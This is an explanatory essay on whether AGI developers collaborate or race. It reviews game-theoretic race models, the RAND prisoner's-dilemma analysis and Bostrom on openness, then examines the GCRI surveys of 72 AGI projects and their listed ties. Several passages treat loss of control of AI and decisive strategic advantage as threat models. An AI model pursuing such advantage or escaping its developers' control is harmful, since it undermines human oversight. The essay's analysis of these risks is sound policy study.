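# Is the artificial general intelligence research community collaborative or competitive? The evidence

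## The question, and what would count as a race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can reason and act across a wide range of domains, rather than a system built for one task. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could do almost nothing else, whereas an AGI could learn chess and then chemistry or contract law. Dozens of groups say they are trying to build an AGI, or do research toward one; these are AGI projects. Whether they work together or compete affects how much care they are likely to take.

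Writers on the risks of AGI mostly expect a race. They argue that the first project to succeed would gain so much that each has a reason to hurry and skimp on precautions, even though all would be safer if all took care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this mathematically in *Racing to the precipice*. More recently, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applied the idea to companies, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applied it to the United States and China.

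*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), written for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, identified 72 active projects. Like GCRI's first count, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), it found many interconnections, meaning ties between two projects through people, a parent organisation or joint work. Fitzgerald and colleagues took these ties as a sign of a community "at least in part working together towards common goals", and contrasted this with the competition that the risk literature assumes.

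### Two communities under one name

Part of the disagreement may come from the word "community". AGI is a small academic field with its own society, journal and conference. The AGI Society (2026), a nonprofit, says its job is to ease cooperation and communication among researchers, and it held its nineteenth annual conference in San Francisco in July 2026. The AGI Society community consists of the society and the mostly small academic and independent projects around it, such as NARS, which Pei Wang leads at Temple University, and the open-source project OpenCog, which Ben Goertzel leads.

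The 72 projects of 2020 leave out most of the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models and that people now have in mind when they speak of a race. Aguirre's *Who's Involved?* lists nine companies as intending to build AGI or superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability): OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and the Chinese companies Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Only three of the nine have a project among the 72: OpenAI, DeepMind, and Meta through CommAI, a project of what was then Facebook. Fitzgerald and colleagues also left out groups working only on deep learning, the neural-network technique behind today's leading models, unless the group said outright that it was trying to build AGI, because there was too much deep learning to survey project by project.

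Fitzgerald and colleagues classed most projects as small to medium, where small meant about five full-time staff or fewer and large meant fifty or more. The frontier companies operate on a much larger scale, together investing hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke in The Wire China.

Projects also differ in openness. In the 2020 data, 11 of the 15 projects at academic institutions had publicly available code, compared with 14 of the 39 at private corporations. When OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in 2024, it disclosed little about the methods behind the model.

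A survey that counts projects gives a five-person university group the same weight as DeepMind. That is reasonable for a census but misleading for a question about racing, because the small group may have no prospect of building AGI first and so nothing to lose by sharing. The two communities also don't always mean the same thing by AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues note that an AI can be general without being highly sophisticated. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, require AGI to be at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. A project that built AGI in the weaker sense could gain very little power from it.

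The communities do overlap. Invezz's *AGI-26 brings top researchers together to debate future of AI* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind researchers were on the speaker list for the July conference. Some people inside the field also share outside critics' worry about racing. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership of GoodAI, a Prague company among the 72, announced a "Race Avoidance" challenge for January 2018 to collect ideas for reducing the danger. Still, university groups may share code and staff while OpenAI and Anthropic compete hard, so we can conclude little about either set of organizations from evidence about the other.

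### Collaboration, rivalry and race

Projects collaborate when they deliberately pool work or knowledge, or exercise restraint together, toward a shared end. Using another project's published work is not enough. Google published the transformer, the neural-network design underlying current language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google, but the two companies had not pooled anything.

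Rivalry means that projects compete for customers, staff, money or credit, whether or not being first to AGI matters. Most industries have rivalry in this sense. A race is rivalry in which projects believe that the first to reach AGI gains a decisive advantage, and give up time or safety to be first. A fourth possibility, easy to forget with a list of 72 names, is that many projects take no notice of each other.

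The race narrative is the claim that such a race is under way or likely. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) treats the narrative and an actual race as separate sources of risk. The distinction also matters when reading evidence, because a company that wants lighter regulation has reason to promote the narrative whether or not it is racing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the story of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings.

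The claim that AGI projects race breaks into three parts, each of which can be checked separately:

1. Prize: the first project to reach AGI gains a large and lasting advantage over the rest.
2. Belief: the projects think that such a prize exists and act on the thought.
3. Sacrifice: they give up time or safety that they would otherwise have kept, in order to be first.

The prize comes in a strong and a weak version. The strong version is what Nick Bostrom, a philosopher of AI risk, called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other superiority to dominate the world completely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include this in their concept of a race because they think a race needs a clearly defined goal state. They point out that nobody speaks of a GDP race, although every country would like to grow faster than its neighbours. In the weak version, the prize is commercial.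 *The AI Risk Spectrum* likens AI development to a "winner-take-all" contest, in which the first company to reach key capabilities captures a disproportionate share of the rewards.

Both versions have critics. The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that military AI has no finish line and that AI products show few network effects (the way a telephone becomes more useful as more people own one), so an early lead need not last. They also think that a leader's advances spread to its competitors. Once OpenAI had released its reasoning model o1, competitors knew that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1.

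Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that the strongest argument for a lasting lead is that AI could improve itself and so compound its maker's advantage, but they doubt that the gains would keep growing exponentially. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if self-improvement were very rapid, the leader might lose control of its own systems, and with it the advantage. In a 2025 letter quoted by the Lowy Institute, Dan Wang, who writes about China, expects Chinese laboratories to reach superintelligence soon after American ones unless getting there first gives an immediate, decisive advantage. Nobody has yet gained such an advantage, so the dispute rests on argument and analogy.

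Project leaders' beliefs about the prize are easier to investigate than the prize itself, and they matter more for predicting conduct. Leaders who wrongly think that the winner takes everything will hurry just as much as leaders who are right, and leaders who don't believe in a real prize won't hurry to win it. So Arbel and Tokson could be entirely correct that the race has no finish line, even if several companies are trying to reach one first. They also warn that talk of a race may create one.

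Besides belief in a prize, a race requires some "enmity", the term in race models for how much worse a team thinks a rival's success would be than its own. A team that would be nearly as happy to see a rival build AGI as to build it itself has little reason to take risks to get there first, however large the prize.

Sacrifice is the hardest of the three to establish because it requires knowing what the project would have done without a close rival. Cutting a safety test short is not enough on its own to establish it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* mentions the quarterly pressure on public companies to show investors progress, which leaves little room for safety work that takes months or years. That pressure would exist even if AGI were impossible, and a company that gave in to it would be showing fairly ordinary rivalry.

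Experimenters can set up the comparison. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in pairs chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and the researchers tested whether people responded to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race. Falling behind led participants to choose unsafe development. Nobody controls which real companies are behind, so the comparison has to come from documents, testimony, or watching the same company when its rivals are near and when they are far away.

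Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define an actor as racing if the goal of reaching AGI before others primarily drives its decisions on AI development. They then argue that racing in this sense involves a willingness to trade some safety for advantage. The definition above includes the sacrifice of safety itself, which makes it easier to apply. Outsiders can rarely tell which of a company's motives is primary, but they can sometimes find out whether it shortened a test.

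### Rivals that cooperate

Projects can race in some parts of their work and collaborate in others. Fitzgerald and colleagues record that DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the four largest projects in their survey, were still collaborating on safety research in 2020. Competitors in many industries agree on technical standards while competing for customers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, writing mainly about states, list other areas where rivals could cooperate, including preventing severe misuse, evaluating how well AI systems follow human values, and verifying that each side keeps its agreements. They cite the Cold War as proof that geopolitical rivals can cooperate substantially.

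A project in a race has a selfish reason to help its rivals with safety. If a rival's careless system could cause a catastrophe, teaching the rival to build it more safely protects everyone, without necessarily revealing how to make the system more capable. Projects can therefore race while doing joint safety research, and they can share a safety standard while poaching each other's engineers. Asking which activities the projects pool and which they guard makes more sense than asking for one verdict on the whole field.

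### Which evidence could tell the difference

An observation helps to decide between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one of them than under the other. Diagnostic evidence is evidence for which that difference is large. The standard rule for updating is a multiplication:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the observation if the field is collaborative ÷ probability of the observation if the field is racing)

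Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 90% of collaborative fields would have shared staff, meaning people who work for two projects or have moved from one to another. Suppose also that 80% of racing fields would have them, because specialists are scarce and change jobs. Finding shared staff would then multiply the odds of collaboration by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125. Someone who began by thinking collaboration 50% likely would move to about 53%.

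On the same invented numbers, finding no shared staff would be more informative. The chance of finding none is 10% in a collaborative field and 20% in a racing one, so it would halve the odds that the field is collaborative.

Ties within a small field are not independent, because the same few universities trained many of the people and the same few employers hire them. Ten independent ties, each worth a factor of 1.125, would multiply the odds by about 3.2, but in a small field the tenth tie adds much less than the first. The rule also compares only two hypotheses at a time. Closed code is more likely in a race than in a collaboration, but it is just as likely under ordinary rivalry, and Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest commercial secrecy as one explanation for the closed code of the newer private companies.

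Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reason this way when they argue that no race to AGI is under way. They observe that governments invest relatively little in cutting-edge systems, that talent still flows between leading laboratories and countries, and that many frontier models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained model. They say all this would be quite unlikely in an actual race. The argument has some force for a race between states, since a government determined to win would probably try to keep its researchers at home and its best models secret.

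This evidence is much weaker against a race between companies, which is what Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the AGI race is. A company cannot easily stop its researchers from leaving, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh count competition for a limited pool of talent among the real shifts in strategy behind the race rhetoric. The flow of staff is therefore close to worthless as evidence against this race, though it can be fair evidence against the other. A company that has fallen behind may also give its model away to weaken the leader's business.

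Stronger evidence comes from actions that would set a racing project back. The clearest case is a project giving a competitor unpublished methods for making models more powerful, because it gives up the advantage that a race is about. If such sharing had a 30% chance of happening in a collaborative field and a 2% chance in a racing one (these numbers are also invented), seeing it would multiply the odds that the field is collaborative by 15, raising a 50% probability to about 94%. Giving up a lead would be similarly strong evidence, for instance if the project in front stopped so that others could catch up, or merged its work with a competitor's. The project would have to do this by choice, since a company that halts because its system failed or its money ran out has shown no restraint.

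By contrast, an internal order to shorten a safety test because a rival is about to release would be evidence of both belief and sacrifice. Citations are evidence of neither, because a researcher can cite a competitor's paper without giving anything up. A citation network, which maps who cites whom, therefore mostly shows who reads whom. A co-authorship network, which links researchers or organisations that have written papers together, shows joint work, though usually on results that everyone involved was willing to publish.

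The public record also shows cooperation more readily than competition. Joint papers and partnerships are announced, while a cancelled test or a refusal to share may leave no trace outside the company. Fitzgerald and colleagues worked only from published information, so they could find a shared employee far more easily than a skipped precaution.

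## Why the risk literature expects AGI projects to race

Most writers who expect AGI projects to race reached that view by reasoning about incentives, and few of them studied actual projects. This reasoning predates most of the frontier developers and was first applied to states. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) discusses a dispute about regulation in which some writers wanted governments to slow work on intelligent machines to allow time to make them safe. Others replied that this would fail because jurisdictions compete, and a few compared it to the failures of nuclear non-proliferation.

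Shulman (2011) then described how AI might differ from nuclear weapons. In an "intelligence explosion", where AI systems improve AI systems in a self-reinforcing cycle, a small lead in research could produce a massive military disparity. The research would carry a high risk of accidental catastrophe, and treaties would be harder to verify and enforce. Shulman concluded that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to coordinate.

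The argument depends mostly on the claim that a small lead could bring a large advantage. If being a month ahead gave a country only a month's advantage, it would have little reason to skip a safety test to save the month. Shulman also cited the philosopher David Chalmers's point that humanity might choose to restrict or slow advanced AI even if it could build it. The prospect of overwhelming military advantage gives states a reason not to do so.

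### The Armstrong model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman expressed the argument as a mathematical model in *Racing to the precipice*, a 2013 technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that the journal AI & Society published in 2016. The players in their model are "teams", which could be companies or countries.

In the model, n teams want to build the first AI. Each team has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest x − s builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s, where s is the winner's own level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

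A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In their model, Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. They suggest that teams could get there gradually, each reducing its safety a little as the others reduce theirs.

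Take the case where each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team that considers trimming its safety has two effects to weigh. It becomes slightly more likely to overtake a rival, and winning instead of losing is worth about s × e to it. (Winning gives it s on average, while a win by a similarly careful rival gives it s × (1 − e).) But if it was going to win anyway, the trim has only made a disaster more likely. The two effects balance when

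s = x ÷ (1 + e(n − 1)),

with s capped at 1. For a team with a capability of 0.9, the formula gives:

| Teams | Enmity | Safety chosen | Chance of disaster if this team wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.18 | 82% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 70% |

Going from two teams to five does more harm here than halving the enmity can offset. Even with enmity close to zero, the formula gives a safety of only about 0.9, because the teams' scores are then so close that a team can overtake many rivals with a tiny cut in safety.

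The maximum capability, µ, represents how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is high, the most able team will probably win whatever the others do, so teams gain little by skimping on safety. Raising µ lowers the risk of disaster in every version of the model. When µ is close to zero, teams take no precautions.

More teams don't always mean more danger, however. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 1, the paper's formulas give a 56% risk of disaster for two teams and 72% for five. With µ at 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, and in a large field the winner is less likely to be weak. So we can't judge how dangerous the competition is from the number of AGI projects unless we also know how much skill matters.

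### Why knowing more about rivals can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when every team knows every other team's capability. The most capable team then always wins, but the runner-up limits how careful the leader can be. If the gap in capability between them is d, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than d below the leader's. It will do so only if it minds the leader's victory enough to accept the extra risk. The leader can therefore set its safety level to at most d ÷ e without provoking a challenge, where e measures how much the runner-up minds the leader's victory.

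Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9 and enmity is 1. If the runner-up's capability is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. If the runner-up's is 0.8, the leader chooses 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. A leader that didn't know its single rival's capability would choose 0.45 in both cases, so knowing it makes the leader safer when the rival is far behind and much less safe when the rival is close.

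The average effect depends on enmity and on µ. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these overall risks of disaster:

| Enmity | µ | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest, because a team that can't tell whether it is weak or strong, ahead or behind, never has reason to think a small cut in safety would be decisive. Otherwise the pattern is mixed. In the last row, teams that know everything are safer than teams that know only about themselves, so the popular summary that "information increases the risk" is too simple.

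In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers had little idea even of their own capabilities, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Today's frontier developers can try each other's products on the day of release, so they are probably closer to the last column.

In the model, when capabilities are public, the leader takes fewer precautions because a rival is close behind, whereas participants in the *Falling Behind* experiment turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. A study of real companies should therefore examine both leaders and laggards.

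### Openness can tighten a race

In his 2017 article *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom considered what happens when developers share capability itself by publishing their code, algorithms and scientific insights. Developers with the same algorithms differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can work near the state of the art, and the last stage of the race becomes more closely contested.

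In a close race, the leader can't pause without losing its lead. Bostrom imagines that making an AI controllable takes six months of extra work, which can only begin once the rest of the system is fully functional. A developer a year ahead could do this work and still be first, but one only a month ahead would be overtaken by a less careful developer. The more developers are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will continue without safeguards, and the harder it is for all of them to agree to wait.

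Safety measures that weaken a system face the same problem. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a comfortable lead could use it and stay ahead.

Bostrom thinks that openness about safety techniques and about an organization's goals is plausibly good. Openness about capabilities also makes it less likely that a small group will monopolize the benefits of advanced AI, and preventing such a monopoly was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI. But he worries about sharing that narrows the gap between competitors, and he mentions the movement of staff and interns as one way ideas spread.

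He also gives selfish reasons for companies to be open. Researchers prefer employers who let them publish and speak at conferences, partly because this builds their reputation, so a company that wants to hire the best researchers has a reason to allow publication. A company may also give software away to increase demand for its consulting and technical support.

Bostrom and *Racing to the precipice* describe separate effects of sharing technologies or discoveries, so their views on ties between projects are compatible. *Racing to the precipice*, the earlier paper, lists such sharing among the ways to reduce enmity. The formula for public capabilities (safety equals gap divided by enmity) can account for both effects.

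If two teams have an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.6. Suppose they then exchange staff and methods, which halves enmity to 0.5 but shrinks the gap to 0.1. The leader's safety falls to 0.2, and enmity would have to drop to about 0.17 to restore it to 0.6. These numbers are invented, and different ones would make the exchange a good idea. But a tie between two projects doesn't by itself show whether it made them safer.

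Exchanges limited to safety methods seem better, because they can reduce enmity without narrowing the gap between projects. A full merger also avoids the problem, since it removes a competitor.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

The Armstrong model assumes that the teams are in the race. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) asked when speeding up is worthwhile. In their model, two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk.

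Abraham and colleagues model two countries developing AGI. The country that gets it first receives a payoff A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which represents misuse, loss of control or war between great powers. If only one accelerates, the country that stays at the baseline pace wins with probability q, which they assume is less than one half.

A country that accelerates while its rival stays at the baseline raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − q. This increases its expected payoff by (0.5 − q) × (A − B), so it has reason to accelerate if that gain exceeds c.

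With invented values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 0.3 for q, the gain from accelerating is 16. If c is 10, a country that accelerates alone gets 66, compared with the 60 it would get if both held back. Accelerating is also the better choice if the rival accelerates, so both countries do it and end up with 50 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse than if they had cooperated.

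When c is 30, a country that accelerates alone gets 46, less than the 60 it gets if both are cautious, so it has no temptation to cheat a rival it trusts. But if it expects the rival to accelerate, it should accelerate too, since it gets 30 that way and only 14 by holding back. Economists call this a coordination game. Both countries prefer mutual caution, and neither wants to abandon it as long as each believes the other will stay cautious.

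Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think that a race to superintelligence has this second structure, which they call a "trust dilemma". They argue that the usual reasons for racing are self-defeating. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, a race risks great power conflict, loss of control of the AI and damage to liberal democracy. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, similarly found that cumulative shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

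A 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates the level of risk at which the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. It assumes that the alternative to racing is that nobody builds superintelligence. If losing control would be k times as bad as winning would be good, neither side gains by building alone once the winner's chance of losing control exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + k), which is 10% when k is 9. This threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival. The post is a reply to an advocate of racing who had claimed that restraint makes no sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". On the post's assumptions, that is true only for people who think victory would be at least as good as doom would be bad.

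Some decision-makers may think that. A commenter on the post pointed out that someone who expects superintelligence to save them from ageing and death has a lot to gain from building it quickly. The post's author replied that government officials probably don't think this way, but the heads of AI companies might. If so, the same estimate of the danger could put governments in a coordination game and companies in a prisoner's dilemma.

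### When AGI looks close

Projects don't make this choice once. Abraham and colleagues therefore also let their two countries choose in every round until AGI arrives. In each round there is a probability p that it doesn't arrive, and the countries then collect ordinary returns on their investment: C each if both stay at the baseline, or F for a country that accelerates alone. If each country commits to one pace from the start, mutual caution holds when

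((1 − p) ÷ p) × ((0.5 − q)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

With the invented numbers from the prisoner's dilemma above, the second bracket is 16 − 10 = 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, caution has to earn only about 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, caution has to earn 6 more, because ordinary returns count for less when AGI seems nearer.

It isn't obvious that caution would earn more, because a company that releases products faster than its competitors usually expects to make more money in the meantime. Where that is true, this version of the model doesn't help anyone in a prisoner's dilemma.

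Each country could still keep the other cautious by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other ever did. Abraham and colleagues show that this can work when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and mutual caution has a higher payoff than mutual acceleration. Each side must also be able to detect cheating.

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, describe how states' incentives to cooperate on AGI could change suddenly. In 1932 no amount of money would have produced an atomic bomb by 1935, because physicists could not break the problem into engineering tasks. By 1942 they were able to do so. Levin and Maas call the corresponding stage in AI a "runway", at which a government could buy rapid progress toward AGI. They expect that states previously content to cooperate would then face a prisoner's dilemma.

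In 2020, Levin and Maas judged that the field had probably not reached the "runway", the stage at which the path to AGI is clear enough for a huge, well-funded sprint to speed up its development. Their evidence was that no AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, although several technology companies could have provided it. They estimated that a sprint on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $80 billion a year, which they thought was beyond the means of the private sector. The frontier companies now invest hundreds of billions of dollars between them. Much of that pays for ordinary AI products, so it doesn't prove that investors see a clear path to AGI, but low funding can no longer be used as evidence that the field is short of the runway. Companies can also now spend on a scale that Levin and Maas expected only of states.

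### The argument in 2026

The most recent full restatement is *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung published in October 2026. They warn that a country that races could lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of the AI. They also explain how the last danger, which the Armstrong model describes, might come about. A race shortens the time available for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It also draws money and staff away from safety research, promotes secrecy and makes it harder for rivals to collaborate on that research.

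Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare the attitude behind an AI race to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They warn that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. *Racing to the precipice* would assign anyone who held the Cold War view an enmity above 1, meaning that they would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. The paper mentions this case but leaves it out of its analysis, so its worst results may understate the danger between bitter enemies.

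Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely rather than slow down, because a healthy lead would give it time to stop and get safety right. The model partly supports his argument, since a leader with a bigger gap can take more safety precautions. Rendall and colleagues object that China might not accept a growing American lead, and that the leader might not use its lead to improve safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would. The model can't settle this disagreement because it takes each team's capability as given and leaves out efforts to increase it.

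Besides competition with a single rival, they worry that AI development may suffer from the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of many actors decides the outcome for all. They cite Daniel Dewey's work on strategies for a fast takeoff, among others. Their evidence of many actors includes the 72 projects in the 2020 survey, some of which dismissed safety concerns. But the curse applies only if an incautious project is able to build AGI, and many of the 72 were very small.

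### Changing the game

If the payoffs cause a race, changing them might stop it. In the RAND example with c at 10, if the two countries agreed to share the benefits of AGI so that the loser's payoff rose from 20 to 60, the gain from accelerating would fall from 16 to 8. That is less than the cost, so the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination game. Sharing benefits has much the same effect as lowering enmity, because both make a rival's success less bad.

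Abraham and colleagues point to research on other ways to change the incentives to race. Han and colleagues (2021) studied rewards, punishments and sanctions between competitors. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) studied the cost of computing power, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied what competitors know about each other. A safety rule binding all companies could make accelerating less useful, since none could gain much time by cutting the required tests.

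Rivals can also share safety research while racing. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

Another reply concerns the rhetoric of a race, which Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh treated as a risk in its own right in 2018. The RAND model shows how such rhetoric could make itself true. In every version of the model, a country wants to accelerate if it believes that its rival will. This belief decides the outcome in the coordination game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where the country would accelerate anyway. In the coordination game, two governments that would both prefer to be careful can start racing because each has heard that the other already is. Rendall and colleagues fear something like this between the United States and China, and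 think it far from clear that the two are already in a race.

### Which assumptions need data

*Racing to the precipice* proves that, in its model, teams will take risks they would all rather avoid if the first to finish gains a great deal, precautions slow teams down and the teams dislike each other's success. This result follows from the model's assumptions, and the paper contains no data on any project. Evidence of ties between projects therefore can't refute the result, but it can help show whether the assumptions hold.

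The number of teams, n, includes only teams that could plausibly win, not every project a survey finds. Counting every project could put n at 72 when the true figure is closer to five, and the tables above show how much that difference matters.

The model also draws each team's capability independently. But the capabilities of projects that share staff, read the same papers and copy each other's products will tend to rise together, which keeps the gaps between them small. Small gaps make a race dangerous when everyone can see them. The interconnections in the surveys could therefore be a reason to expect less safety than the model predicts, unless they also reduce enmity.

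Precautions may not always slow a project down. Abraham and colleagues note that hasty development could cause minor accidents and a public backlash, which would slow the developer down. They also list the possibility that followers gain more than leaders by learning from the first mover's efforts. Records of what happened to companies after rushed or delayed releases would help test these possibilities.

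The RAND model also assumes that its two countries have the same payoffs and agree about the risks, and that each country directs its companies. Real governments and companies may see the dangers differently. If the companies set the pace themselves, they could keep competing even if the two governments agreed to be careful.

Enmity is probably the hardest of these factors to measure, and no inventory of projects records it. Leaders talk about it, but a chief executive who calls a competitor reckless may be sincere or may be trying to recruit the competitor's engineers.

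## What the surveys of AGI projects found

The main evidence that AGI projects form a collaborative community comes from GCRI's two surveys. The first, which Seth Baum carried out alone, was published in 2017 and identified 45 projects in 30 countries. The second, which he wrote with co-authors in 2020, identified 72 projects in 37 countries. Baum and his co-authors mainly wanted to establish who was building AGI, so that debates about its ethics, risk and policy could start from facts, and collaboration was a side issue. Both surveys predate Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence.

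### How a project got onto the list

Baum went through 11 technical surveys, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* and seven years of AGI conference proceedings. He also checked two online lists and searched Google and Google Scholar. For the second survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues read the journal issues and proceedings published since, took suggestions from readers, and added searches of Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

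The 2020 list has 39 projects that the first survey lacked. The old methods found 13 of them, and the new sources added another 26: 14 from Crunchbase, 11 from GitHub and one from a reader.

A project qualified if it called itself an AGI project or was trying to build AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence, and if it had shown some activity in the previous three years. A blog post was enough to count as activity. Uber AI Labs therefore counts as active in 2020, although Uber closed it that year. So does Astrum, a Canadian start-up that may have had no full-time staff after its founder took a job elsewhere.

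Fitzgerald and colleagues put another 39 projects in an appendix because they claimed to focus on AGI but showed little sign of working on it. Some may have used the term to attract attention.

For every project on the main list, they then coded seven attributes:

- the type of institution
- whether its code is open
- any military connections
- the countries it works in
- its stated goals
- its engagement with safety
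- its size

Ties between projects are not among the seven. Nobody went down the list asking which of the other 71 each project worked with.

The survey's closest measure of collaboration is its list of each project's partner institutions, and 56 of the 72 entries list none. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted only formal partnerships. They left out joint papers because many projects publish with too many outsiders to list practically. ACT-R, a model of human cognition developed at Carnegie Mellon University, has no partners in the data, although its website lists 110 collaborating institutions. The survey therefore leaves out a lot of collaboration, though we can't tell how much of it is with other AGI projects.

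### The listed ties as a network

The evidence for interconnection is a single paragraph of examples. It begins by saying that there are "some" interconnections, whereas the executive summary says that "many" of the projects are interconnected. The paragraph names 11 ties, which fall into six kinds:

| Kind of tie | Projects | What connects them |
|---|---|---|
| Current joint work | DeepMind and OpenAI | Research on AGI safety |
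| Current joint work | Animats and NNAISENSE | Collaboration between a small Swedish-led project and a Swiss company |
| Shared leader or founder | OpenCog and SingularityNET | Ben Goertzel leads both |
| Shared leader or founder | Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project | Henry Markram started both of these brain-simulation projects in Lausanne |
| Shared parent or investor | China Brain Project and the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence | Both belong to the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
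| Shared parent or investor | OpenAI and Microsoft Research AI | Microsoft owns the second and has invested in the first |
| Shared researcher | AIXI and DeepMind | Marcus Hutter, who leads the theoretical project AIXI, was on leave at DeepMind |
| Shared researcher | ANSNA and NARS | Patrick Hammer of the NARS team created ANSNA |
| Past link | Sigma and Soar | Sigma's leader used to co-lead Soar |
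| Past link | ACT-R and Leabra | A former joint project |
| Borrowed ideas | ANSNA and HTM | ANSNA draws on HTM, a brain-inspired design from the company Numenta |

Seventy-two projects make 2,556 possible pairs (72 × 71 ÷ 2), so the 11 ties cover 0.4% of them. This percentage makes collaboration look rarer than it is, because even if every project worked closely with exactly one other, the 36 ties would cover only 1.4% of the pairs.

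Of the 72 projects, 19 have a listed tie to another project and 53 have none. The 19 form eight clusters, six of which are pairs. The largest cluster consists of AIXI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft Research AI. No chain of listed ties connects DeepMind or OpenAI to OpenCog or NARS, the best-known projects of the AGI Society community. Hutter's leave is the only listed link between an academic project and a frontier developer.

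These counts are minimums, because Fitzgerald and colleagues offered the ties as examples. Their entries on individual projects reveal at least three more:

- Cerenaut, an Australian company, and the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Tokyo nonprofit, name each other as partners.
- GoodAI used Facebook's CommAI in a public challenge it sponsored.
- The group behind AERA, an Icelandic project, worked on a 2016 safety paper whose first author, Bas Steunebrink, co-founded NNAISENSE.

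Adding these brings the total to 14 ties and 24 projects, a third of the list. A proper search of joint papers would probably find others.

However, the same entries weaken some of the original 11. Most of the 2017 Animats team seem to have moved on to other projects. Hutter may have paused his work on AIXI when he went to DeepMind. Markram led the Human Brain Project only at first, before it was reorganized after long criticism. The sources for the joint safety research by DeepMind and OpenAI date from 2017.

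Four of the ties also connect projects that are barely separate. Goertzel leads both OpenCog and SingularityNET, and SingularityNET uses OpenCog's technology. ANSNA is a variation on NARS by a research assistant in the same university team. The two Lausanne projects share a founder, a host university and a research strategy, and the two Chinese projects share a parent organization. These ties therefore provide little evidence of how independent groups treat each other.

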